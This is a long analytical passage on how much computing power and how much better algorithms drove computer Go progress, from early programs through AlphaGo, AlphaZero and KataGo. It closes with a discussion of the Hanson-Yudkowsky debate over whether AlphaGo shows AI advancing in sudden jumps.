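Nobody has run Crazy Stone on a cluster like AlphaGo's, but two studies estimate how much computing power contributed to the improvement of Go programs over several decades. Grace concluded in 2013 that hardware was responsible for around half of the progress. Thompson and colleagues reported in 2022 that computing power explains 49% of the variation in strength. These figures measure different things, so their similarity does not mean that they confirm each other.

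### Gain per doubling times number of doublings

Grace's general method was to take the total progress and subtract the part due to hardware. For Go she used the playout tests of Pachi and Dailey's tests of MoGo and FatMan, and took from them a gain of roughly 100 Elo points per doubling. Grace compared this with total progress of about one stone a year. She did not write out the calculation for Go, but it amounts to this:

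hardware's share = (Elo per doubling × doublings a year) / (Elo per stone × stones a year)

If computing power doubles every two years, hardware adds 50 points a year. If a stone is worth 150 points, that is a third of the total improvement. The table shows how this share changes with the two least certain inputs.

| Computing power doubles | Stone worth 100 Elo (about 15 kyu) | Stone worth 150 Elo (average, 5 kyu to 6 dan) | Stone worth 230 Elo (6 dan) |
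|---|---|---|---|
| Every two years | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Every year | 100% | 67% | 43% |

The second row is closer to what programs used, because teams also bought bigger machines. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power of Go programs grew by 95% a year. "Around half" is a fair summary of the table's estimates of the share of compute.

The figure of 100 points per doubling is harder to defend. It comes entirely from Monte Carlo programs, partly on the 9×9 board, and Grace applied it to three decades in which such programs led for only the last seven years. If hardware had added nothing before 2006 and 50 to 100 points a year afterwards, its share of the 30-stone gain would be 8% to 16%. Hardware did help before 2006, because faster computers deepened local searches, but its true share up to 2013 was probably well below half. Grace called her survey a collection of "first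 glances" and suggested running historical programs on modern hardware to separate the effects of hardware and software.

### A regression on 104 observations

Thompson and colleagues took a statistical approach. They collected games between programs and people, mostly from Nick Wedd's table, and asked developers and players for missing details. They rated the programs in European points, with 100 points to a rank, and measured computing power in gigaflops, or billions of arithmetic operations per second. Little is known about the computers that early programs used, so the analysis starts in 1990.

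The line that best fits their 104 observations is

rating = 1,501 + 246 × log₁₀(gigaflops)

A program with one gigaflop should therefore play at about 6 kyu, and each tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 246 points, or 2½ ranks. The standard error of the slope is 24, so chance can't explain the correlation. (The paper prints the same F statistic, 218, for Go and chess. The other Go figures imply about 100, which is still highly significant.)

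For chess, Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, which explained 88% of the variation across 31 observations. They describe the two slopes as similar, but the chess ratings are in ordinary Elo points, while 246 European points are worth about 430 Elo points at 1 dan. The chess analysis also measures computing power differently, by positions examined per second. Faster code raises that number, so some software improvements count as computing power.

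### What "explains 49%" means

The fitted line accounts for 49% of the variance in ratings. The standard deviation of the ratings is about 550 points around their average and 396 around the line. Squaring both gives the variances, and the second is about 51% of the first, which is the share the line leaves unexplained. The typical error in predicting a program's rating from its computing power is still about four ranks.

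The percentage measures how much of the variation in ratings computing power explains statistically, not how much of the progress it caused. If programs gained one rank a year entirely from better methods, while their developers doubled the hardware every year for no benefit, computing power would explain 100% of the variation despite causing none of the progress. If hardware caused all the progress, but each rating came from a single game and was often wrong by several ranks, computing power might explain less than half of the variation.

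Wedd's table contains many single games, so random error probably lowers the figure for Go. The chess data may be less noisy, since from 2006 onwards they come from the World Computer Chess Championship. The difference between 49% and 88% therefore doesn't show that better methods mattered more in Go than in chess.

Thompson and colleagues' theoretical model gives a different figure for hardware's share. In it, hardware's contribution is the slope, 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, times the yearly growth in computing power. For Go, computing power grew by 0.29 orders of magnitude a year, which gives 246 × 0.29 = 71 points a year. That is 85% of the total progress of 84 points a year, although the 84 points also cover the years before 1990.

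The result also depends on the form of the equation. When Thompson and colleagues used the logarithm of the rating, the share of variation explained rose from 49% to 63% in Go and fell from 88% to 80% in chess. There is little reason to prefer the logarithm, because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the logarithmic result without changing any prediction about who wins.

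Another problem is that the paper's ratings for AlphaGo Zero and the best human cannot come from the European scale. If the regression includes ratings like these, the strongest programs are too high on the graph, and because they also used the most computing power, the line is too steep. For instance, AlphaGo's lead of 5.3 ranks over Crazy Stone would count as 1,211 points instead of 530. It is unclear how many such ratings the regression includes.

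### Hardware and method rising together

Thompson and colleagues' main Go regression has only one explanatory variable, computing power. Programmers were also improving their methods over the same years, so the slope includes some of that effect. The two effects are difficult to separate because the year alone explains 74% of the variation in Go programs' computing power. They removed the time trend first in their analysis of oil exploration, but not in the main Go regression.

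Tests of a single program on different hardware avoid this problem and show smaller gains. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) cites ranks for Pachi of 2 dan on a six-core computer and 3 to 4 dan on a 64-machine cluster, which should have run about 200 times as many playouts. The regression line predicts a gain of 5.7 ranks from that increase, but Pachi gained one or two.

Part of the shortfall comes from the search overhead of parallel processors, which *A New Method for Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016) also describes. Pachi's single-machine tests, which had less of this problem, showed gains of 50 to 100 Elo points per doubling, or about 0.9 to 1.7 ranks per tenfold increase, which is still less than 2½ ranks.

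On these figures, hardware itself accounts for between 20% and 70% of the regression's slope. Compute's share would then fall from 85% to somewhere between 15% and 60%.

Thompson and colleagues anticipate the objection that correlation does not establish cause. They argue that experiments within each field prove that more computing power improves performance. The US weather agency, for example, can test whether a computer twice as fast would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. They also point out that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on larger computers if the extra power made no difference.

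These arguments show that computing power helps, but not how much. The paper also cites a test which found that a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Given that result, it is hard to treat the unexplained 12% in chess as the contribution of better algorithms.

Their supplement has a stronger argument for Go. To rule out a correlation between two unrelated trends, they compared changes in rating between successive observations with changes in computing power. For Go, the slope fell only slightly, to 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power, though the share of variation explained fell to 24%. For chess, the slope fell to 93 points and the share to 3%.

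The Go result is good evidence that compute and playing strength aren't correlated only because both rose over time. But neighbouring observations often involve different programs, so the method can change along with the hardware, as it did with AlphaGo.

Developers also choose their hardware partly according to how well their method can use it. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) analyses the bias that this kind of choice can cause in estimates for language models. In its simulations, algorithms improved by 45% a year. A regression estimated only 16.5% a year when developers with better algorithms tended to use more training data, and 93% when they tended to use less. Whitfill argues that this bias affects almost all attempts to measure algorithmic progress from historical data.

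In Go, better methods and larger machines were probably correlated. According to Thompson and colleagues, the cost of the computers used for Go peaked in 2008, when MoGo's developers turned to supercomputers, and again in 2016 with AlphaGo. Both teams used large machines because their search methods could benefit from them. A regression on computing power alone would then overstate the importance of hardware.

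In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues attribute half or more of all improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". This claim is more defensible, but it no longer separates the contribution of hardware from that of algorithms.

### Different returns before and after 2006

A single slope for all years also assumes that a tenfold increase in computing power added as much strength in 1995 as in 2012, but Wedd notes on computer-go.info that Go programs gained little from faster processors in the years before 2006. They could use the extra power again once UCT appeared, because UCT is easy to run in parallel.

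The record before 2006 supports him. HandTalk was at about 5½ kyu in November 1997, and GNU Go was at 5 kyu in the middle of 2006. If processor power doubled every two years, it grew about 20-fold in that time, and the regression line predicts a gain of about three ranks. The actual gain was around half a rank. HandTalk's rank could be wrong by a rank or two, but that would not explain the whole difference.

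DeepMind's 2015 tournament allows a similar estimate for the Monte Carlo period. Crazy Stone finished 1,498 Elo points ahead of GNU Go and used 32 CPUs to GNU Go's one, a difference of five doublings. If each CPU was also four times as fast as in 2006, and only Crazy Stone benefited, there would be two more doublings. At 50 to 100 points each, the seven doublings would account for 350 to 700 points, or 23% to 47% of the gap. The share was similar from 2012 to 2014, when faster hardware probably added 25 to 50 of the roughly 100 points that Crazy Stone gained each year.

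Hardware accounted for a small share of the gains in playing strength before 2006 and perhaps a quarter to a half afterwards. Even the later gains from hardware depended on the programs' method, since GNU Go would have gained almost nothing from another 31 CPUs.

Monte Carlo tree search depended on hardware. If a computer in 2006 could run 32,000 playouts a move, a computer from 1996, five doublings slower, could have run 1,000. Based on Bourki and colleagues' full-board results for MoGo, the program would have been about 1,500 points weaker on the older computer.

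Those results come from self-play. If self-play exaggerated MoGo's gains as much as Pachi's, the real loss would be about 600 points. In 2008, MoGo led GNU Go by only 4½ ranks, or roughly 680 points, so someone who invented Monte Carlo tree search in 1996 might have seen little advantage over knowledge-based programs on the full board.

### Newer research on methods that need scale

The same problem arises in research on language models, but there it concerns training compute, the computation used to train a network before it is run. Studies usually assume that a better algorithm brings the same gain at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption and leaves testing it to future work. On a graph of capability against computing power, the assumption means that better algorithms raise the line without making it steeper, but in Go, Monte Carlo tree search did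 make it steeper.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption on small language models. They compared the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, they estimated that algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

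Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a very long way, from curves fitted to training runs starting at 10¹⁶ operations to a typical 2023 budget about a million times larger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a total gain of 6,930 times from the same research, apparently from an earlier version. Both versions put the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale at about 2.6 times, so the uncertainty is mostly in the scale-dependent part.

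Gundlach and colleagues also found that the measured rate of progress depends on the older algorithm used as the reference. For one series of increasingly large models, efficiency grew by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

The choice of reference program matters in the same way in Go. If both programs ran on faster computers each year, an unchanged copy of MoGo would have pulled further ahead of GNU Go, because GNU Go could hardly use the extra speed. MoGo's method would seem to keep improving, though nobody had changed it. A comparison with an older copy of MoGo on the same new computer would show no improvement.

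*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two models of capability. In the usual model, capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the extreme alternative, this formula holds only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T² until training compute grows. Real programs fall somewhere between the two models, but GNU Go's successors were closer to the second than Grace's calculation implies.

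The same paper offers another explanation for these findings. Researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large computers because computing power was growing. This is plausible for Go too, since both Brügmann and MoGo's developers had parallel computers in mind. If hardware had stopped improving in 2006, programmers would probably have spent more effort on methods for small machines, and could have made more progress without faster computers than these estimates imply.

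## Training compute and what later programs showed

The estimates so far count only playing compute, but DeepMind also used a lot of computation to train AlphaGo's networks. Training compute can partly replace playing compute, because a better-trained network can immediately output a move that would otherwise take a long search to find. With more training, a program can therefore reach the same strength on a smaller machine.

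### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this exchange in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Hex has simple rules and can be played on a board of any size. An existing program plays it perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and Jones used it to anchor his ratings.

He trained about 200 networks by self-play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training, and had the snapshots play one another. Every program used the same small search of 64 positions a move. Ten times as much training compute raised a program's rating by about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling, until the program approached perfect play. This rate was the same on every board size, although each extra line on the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect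 play by seven.

Jones then varied the number of positions searched per move from 1 to 512 on the 9×9 board. With ten times as much training compute, a program needed only about a fifteenth as much compute during play to reach the same strength. A program that searches 30 positions a move would thus match one that searches 450 if it had ten times the training compute, and a program that searches only 2 would match it with a hundred times the training compute. This trade-off stops at one position per move, the smallest possible search.

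Jones had thought that playing took much less compute than training, and was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily. A search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise. Heavy training is therefore worthwhile only if the program plays many games or has to run on a small machine.

Jones warned that his smooth results might be specific to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that ratings also rose steadily with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but both are far smaller games than Go. A given increase in training compute could have a quite different effect on playing strength in Go.

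### AlphaGo Lee, Master and Zero

DeepMind's later programs played much better than the one that beat Fan Hui, while using less hardware. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the programs at five seconds a move in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which calls the October 2015 version AlphaGo Fan and the March 2016 version AlphaGo Lee.

| Program | Elo rating | Playing hardware |
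|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 | One network evaluation a move |

The first two ratings take account of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because games between versions of AlphaGo alone gave unrealistically high numbers. The rating of 3,739 therefore does not independently confirm the estimate of 3,740 from the Lee match. The ratings of Master and Zero are based on games between programs and may still be somewhat inflated, though Master beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

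DeepMind gave AlphaGo Lee larger networks than AlphaGo Fan and trained them for longer. Its value network also learned from better games, played quickly by the whole program against itself rather than by the policy network alone. DeepMind made these changes at the same time as it moved from GPUs to TPUs, so the gain of almost 600 points can't be divided between method and hardware.

AlphaGo Zero was a larger change. It learned without human games, starting from random play, and its network received only the positions of the stones and whose turn it was. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the program no longer ran playouts. Its training repeated three steps:

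1. The program played games against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move, with one network evaluation in each.
2. The search usually ended up preferring better moves than the network had first suggested. Training adjusted the network's move probabilities towards the search's preferences, and its value estimates towards the results of the games.
3. The improved network guided the next round of searches, which produced still better moves to learn from.

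AlphaGo Fan's self-play used only the policy network, which took one evaluation per move. AlphaGo Zero's self-play took 1,600 evaluations per move, so the new method used far more hardware in training to need less in play.

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. It then beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 TPUs to its opponent's 48. That score alone implies a lead of at least about 600 Elo points. DeepMind trained a second version, with a network twice as deep, for 40 days. This version, the one in the table, beat Master 89–11.

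Learning from human games turned out to be unnecessary. DeepMind trained a copy of the three-day version's network on KGS games, and it predicted 54% of professional moves, compared with 49% for the self-taught network. But the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within a day. Master, which was rated 327 points below Zero, is a less direct comparison. It used the new network design and training method, but started from human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted inputs and playouts.

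### Testing the network design separately

DeepMind also ran an experiment that largely separates the effect of network design from that of training data. It trained four networks, which differed in two ways, on the same two million games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero. It then used each network in AlphaGo Zero's search at five seconds a move.

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so make very deep networks easier to train, raised the program's rating by more than 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Part of that second gain came from speed, since the program now evaluated one network instead of two. DeepMind thought it mattered more that a network with two tasks had to learn features useful for both.

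The new design needed somewhat more computation. AlphaGo Lee's two networks had 12 main layers each, or 24 together, and the combined residual network had 39. If all the layers were equally wide, the combined network needed about 1.6 times as much arithmetic for each position. AlphaGo Fan had gained about 60 points per doubling of its hardware, so the extra arithmetic can't explain much of the 1,200-point gain. The comparison was between closely related programs, and the gain against other opponents may have been smaller.

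### What the training cost

According to DeepMind's 2016 paper, training AlphaGo Fan's networks on 50 GPUs took about three weeks for the first policy network, a day to improve it through self-play, and a week for the value network. That is about 1,450 GPU-days, or four GPU-years. Generating the 30 million games for the value network took additional compute, but probably not much, because the games involved no search. If each GPU performed two trillion useful operations a second, the total was about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, though it could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

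This was already a lot of compute for its time. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected training figures for more than 100 AI systems and placed AlphaGo at the start of a new group of large-scale systems, which used 10 to 100 times as much training compute as others of the period. They chose the group's members partly by intuition and were not confident that it was a separate group.

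The number of games AlphaGo Zero played gives a rough estimate of its training compute. In the 40-day run, it played 29 million games. At 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, that is about nine trillion network evaluations. Each took about 34 billion operations, for a total of 3 × 10²³. The researcher Alex Lyzhov, cited by Sevilla and colleagues, found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. The usual figure for GPT-3 is 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which puts AlphaGo Zero at 2 × 10²³. Both estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, since games vary in length and the program could reuse parts of earlier searches. The three-day run needed about a twelfth as much compute as the 40-day run.

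The 40-day run therefore used roughly a thousand times as much training compute as AlphaGo Fan. At the Hex rate, that increase would make up for a 3,400-fold cut in playing compute. In the last row of the ratings table, AlphaGo Zero's network without search is only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, whose GPUs could complete around 180,000 network evaluations in five seconds. Without search, the newer network needed only one evaluation per move. That evaluation took about ten times as much arithmetic as one of AlphaGo Fan's, so the newer network used about 17,000 times less playing compute. These inputs are too rough for the difference between 3,400 and 17,000 to mean much, but they suggest that heavier training could explain most of the reduction in playing hardware, even though better design clearly helped.

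### AlphaZero and the eightfold estimate

AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe training it on Go for 34 hours, using 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 64 newer ones to update the network. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours. When training ended, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days 60–40, a lead of about 70 Elo points.

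Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level with an eighth of the training compute. Their calculation has two parts. AlphaZero's whole training run took 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and it drew level after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

The estimate seems to mix the two versions of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero matched the three-day version, but the factor of 4.4 fits only the 40-day run. In the 2017 paper, AlphaZero played 21 million games with 800 simulations a move, and the three-day AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million with 1,600. Their networks were the same size, so AlphaZero's full run took about 2.1 times as much computation as the three-day version, and the part up to 390,000 steps took about 1.2 times as much. By this count, AlphaZero did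 not reduce the computation needed to reach that level of play in Go.

Hernandez and Brown treated the figure with caution because it covers one year and one research group. They lacked the data for a comparison with AlphaGo Lee. They also argued that such measurements miss most of the progress in methods, because the largest savings in compute come before a program first reaches a new level. For example, simply scaling up DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for Atari video games, to AlphaGo's strength could easily have taken a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo did.

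### Open-source successors

DeepMind did not release its programs, so others rebuilt them. Facebook's version, *ELF OpenGo* (2019), won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Training took 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that Leela Zero, another open-source program, came without a trained network. Volunteers computed one by donating time on their own GPUs, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020).

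KataGo reached superhuman strength without a large company or years of volunteer effort, though these earlier runs had suggested that one or the other was necessary. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) describes training it from random play for 19 days on an average of about 27 V100s, the type of GPU Facebook had used. It overtook ELF OpenGo's final network.

| Program | Training hardware | Chip-years | Result |
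|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 50 GPUs, about 4 weeks | 4 | 8–2 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs, 34 hours | 19 | 60–40 against three-day AlphaGo Zero |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100s, 13 to 14 days | 74 | 20–0 against top professionals |
| KataGo | About 27 V100s, 19 days | 1.4 | 60% to 64% against ELF OpenGo |

The chips differ in speed, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. For AlphaZero, Wu gives 41 TPU-years, citing a later version of DeepMind's paper. KataGo needed about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's training compute. Wu also ran three 400-game matches between KataGo and ELF OpenGo, with each program on a single V100. KataGo won all three by margins equivalent to 69 to 96 Elo points, whether the programs had equal numbers of playouts or equal time.

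Wu estimated that KataGo's advantage over Leela Zero in training compute was a factor of about ten. That figure is less certain because bugs slowed Leela Zero's early training, and the program later learned partly from games played by ELF OpenGo's networks.

To find out where the savings came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training, removing one technique each time. The last column shows how many times as much training KataGo needed to reach the same strength without that technique.

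| Technique | How it works | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly short searches | Only one move in four gets a full search, so the program finishes more games and has more results to learn from | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts | Unlikely moves get a minimum number of tries, which training ignores if the moves turn out badly | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | Some layers combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
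| Predicting the reply | The network also predicts the opponent's next move, as Darkforest's had | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | The network also predicts who will own each point and the final margin | 1.65 |
| Go-specific knowledge | The inputs include liberties, ladders and groups that are certain to live | 1.55 |

The ownership predictions address a problem that AlphaGo's value network also had. When a network predicts the wrong winner, the game result doesn't show which part of the board caused the error. If the network also has to predict the owner of every point, an error about one corner leads to a correction for that corner.

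The product of the six factors is 9.1, well short of 50. Wu thought it was too low because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. Better engineering probably explains some of the remaining gap. The four general techniques account for a factor of 3.6 and the two that depend on Go for 2.6, so handwritten knowledge was still useful, at least for speeding up learning.

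A saving of this size fits other evidence that DeepMind's training was far from optimal. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) used Connect Four and Pentago to fit a curve of the best strength obtainable from a given amount of training compute. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fell well below it. If the curve applied to Go, DeepMind could have had stronger programs for the same compute by training much larger networks for fewer steps. According to the paper, however, Go may not follow the curve, and larger networks take longer to choose a move.

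By November 2022, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's latest networks had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days of training, about 29 times the 513 used in Wu's first run. These networks were even stronger and made KataGo the best publicly available Go program, though specially trained opponents could exploit its mistakes.

A home computer with one of the best consumer graphics cards can now run KataGo at least as fast as in the matches it won against ELF OpenGo, because those cards have overtaken the V100, the 2017 data-centre chip used in the matches. Wu reports that several people had trained KataGo from random play to strong or top amateur level within days on single GPUs. The best Monte Carlo programs had reached that level only in about 2012.

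### What the hardware of 2015 could have done

These results allow an estimate of how much stronger a program could have been in 2015 with later methods. The simplest case is AlphaGo Zero's network without search. A single GPU of the time, running at two trillion operations a second, would have needed about 0.02 seconds for each move. An ordinary PC could therefore have played at a rating of 3,055, 165 points above single-machine AlphaGo and about 1,100 above Crazy Stone.

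But nobody could easily have trained that network in 2015. On the 176 GPUs that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, the 40-day run would have taken more than 25 years at the same speed, and the three-day run over two years.

KataGo's training would have been feasible on 2015 hardware. If one V100 matches ten GPUs of 2015, KataGo's 19-day run equals about 5,100 GPU-days on the older hardware, three and a half times the amount used to train AlphaGo Fan's networks. The same 176 GPUs could have completed it in a month. It would have taken two weeks if a V100 matches only five of the older GPUs, or two months if it matches twenty.

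The playing hardware would not have been an obstacle either. On the same assumption, the single V100 on which KataGo beat ELF OpenGo is equivalent to ten 2015 GPUs, close to the eight in single-machine AlphaGo. ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against top professionals implies that it was at least 300 points stronger than they were, which puts it at 3,800 or more if they are rated about 3,500. KataGo should be rated at least as high, provided that ELF OpenGo did not use much more hardware against the professionals than against KataGo. That would put KataGo at least 900 points, or about four dan, above single-machine AlphaGo's 2,890.

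Better methods could therefore have raised single-machine AlphaGo's Elo rating by about as much as its 961-point lead over Crazy Stone. Running AlphaGo on a cluster with 22 times as many GPUs raised its rating by only 250 points.

Only someone who already knew the methods could have reached this strength. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) traces networks that screen moves and learning through self-play back to Go research of the 1990s, but nobody had scaled such systems to nearly AlphaGo's level. Residual networks, by contrast, first appeared in December 2015, two months after the Fan Hui match. Wu also knew that learning from random play would work, because DeepMind and Facebook had shown it in runs that used far more compute. KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years cover only its final training run, not those earlier projects or Wu's own experiments.

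KataGo also weakens Brundage's argument that superhuman Go was out of reach 10 or 20 years before AlphaGo. Assuming the same two-year doubling of computing power, a 2005 cluster with as many chips as AlphaGo's would have taken about two and a half years to train KataGo, which is slow but conceivable. A 1995 cluster would have taken about 80 years.

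## Whether AlphaGo shows that AI advances in sudden jumps

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how AI would transform the world. Hanson expected gradual change, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve so fast that it would soon outstrip everyone else, which they called "foom". Both later argued about what AlphaGo meant for this debate. In 2021 Yudkowsky resumed it with Paul Christiano, who expects AI to improve fairly smoothly.

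### What counts as a discontinuity

A discontinuity is a new record far above what the earlier trend predicted for its date. Its size is the number of years by which the record is ahead of the trend, and ten years is a convenient threshold for calling a discontinuity large.

A sudden increase in spending can produce a discontinuity even if money buys no more progress than before. Suppose a program gains one stone each time the total effort spent on it doubles, and that effort doubles every year. If a company then multiplies the total by 32 in a single year, the program gains five stones and ends the year four years ahead of trend. Its strength is still on trend when plotted against effort instead of time.

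AlphaGo combined tree search from 2006 with deep move-prediction networks from 2014. It also learned from self-play, as NeuroGo had in 1996. These techniques appeared one at a time over two decades, but playing strength could still have jumped.

A program can also pass quickly through part of the human range without any jump if that part is narrow. By Grace's dates, programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. But only about three of the 38 ranks in that range separate a 6 dan amateur from the best professionals. At one rank a year, programs would have crossed those three ranks in three years. They took two years, from Crazy Stone's 6 dan rank in March 2014 to AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol.

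Brundage suggested that human players may cover only a small part of the possible range of skill, and saw the same pattern in Atari games. Programs were close to human performance only around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016, their mean score across the games was about six times the human level.

DeepMind's programs moved furthest from the old trend after they passed the best humans. The table compares them with a trend of one rank a year, starting from Crazy Stone's 5 dan in January 2012. It converts DeepMind's ratings to ranks at 230 points a rank, counting the 2015 version of Crazy Stone as 6 dan. Ranks above 9 dan don't exist, and the table uses them only to extend the scale.

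| Program | Date | Elo rating | Equivalent dan rank | Trend | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | October 2015 | 1,929 | 6.0 | 8.8 | −2.8 |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 13.9 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 18.7 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 20.2 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

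The last two ratings rely on games between programs and probably overstate the lead. Even if they are accurate, no program in the table was ten years ahead of the trend. The largest single step was 5.3 ranks, from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan, and the rest of the lead built up over two years.

### Smooth ingredients, uneven strength

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo in January 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that it was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He attributed this to the AlphaGo paper, but the paper said that people had thought such a program was a decade away. AlphaGo was at most about 2½ years ahead of the trend itself.

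His later argument doesn't depend on the decade. In 2021 he said that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and that anyone could name its gradual precursors, but that those precursors would not lead smoothly up to AlphaGo on a graph of Go strength. More generally, he argued, a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have far less than 95% of the finished system's ability.

One of his examples is a nuclear chain reaction. Each generation of neutrons triggers the release of the next, and the multiplication factor is the ratio of each generation's size to that of the one before. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls about 22,000-fold at a factor of 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold at 1.001, so a tiny change in the reactor determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away.

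Go offers some support for the idea that a small improvement can produce a large jump in ability. Darkforest's best network predicted human moves only slightly more accurately than the network by Maddison and colleagues, yet it played far better. But AlphaGo had no threshold like that of a nuclear reactor, which can't sustain a reaction at all just below the critical point. Without its value network, AlphaGo was still two ranks stronger than Crazy Stone. The incomplete versions of AlphaGo had intermediate strengths, though nobody had entered such a program in public play before the Fan Hui match.

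Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, as further evidence against Hanson. As he recalled it, Hanson had doubted that a system's basic design mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies. On that view, no single laboratory should get far ahead. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better than its predecessors with a simpler design, and DeepMind was far ahead of everyone else.

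Yudkowsky also emphasised that in two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any AI needing to redesign itself. He had lost money betting against such fast progress because, he wrote, "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

The point about human knowledge is well supported for a program's final strength but weaker for learning speed, since KataGo learned about 2.6 times as fast with techniques that relied on features of Go. The claim that programs had never come close to beating a professional is true only of games without a handicap, because programs given four stones had been beating 9-dan professionals since 2012. DeepMind's lead was temporary, because others soon rebuilt its programs from the published papers.

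Yudkowsky contrasted AlphaGo Zero's three days of training with the centuries people had taken to learn the game. In those three days the program played 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. The comparison shows how much practice a computer can fit into a short time, which is important in itself, but it doesn't show that the program learned more from each game than people do.

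### One game and a whole economy

Hanson did not dispute that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive advance. He answered that his debate with Yudkowsky was about the much broader question of whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy.

Hanson had earlier compared Go programs with the products of individual companies. A small team working in secret can greatly improve one product with a single innovation, so he saw nothing unusual in a jump in Go. A nation's economy grows more steadily because it combines the work of many teams that share what they learn. Hanson thought an AI able to do nearly all the mental work in an economy would resemble a nation more than a product.

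He also expected such an AI to be complicated. Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as algorithms for sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero added another. But most software solves problems by combining many such tools in complex ways, which makes architecture less important than getting many details right.

As one reader objected, AlphaGo Zero replaced this kind of complicated combination with a single tool in Go, and AlphaZero extended the same simple design to chess and shogi. But in all three games the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a program can create unlimited practice for itself, while most jobs have none of these features.

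Hanson asked for a dataset of software projects that would show whether some kinds of AI software improve in larger jumps, and have wider uses, than software usually does. The request was reasonable, and data from one game can't meet it. For the same reason, perfectly smooth progress in Go would not have supported Hanson's view of the economy either.

### A hobby that a large laboratory took over

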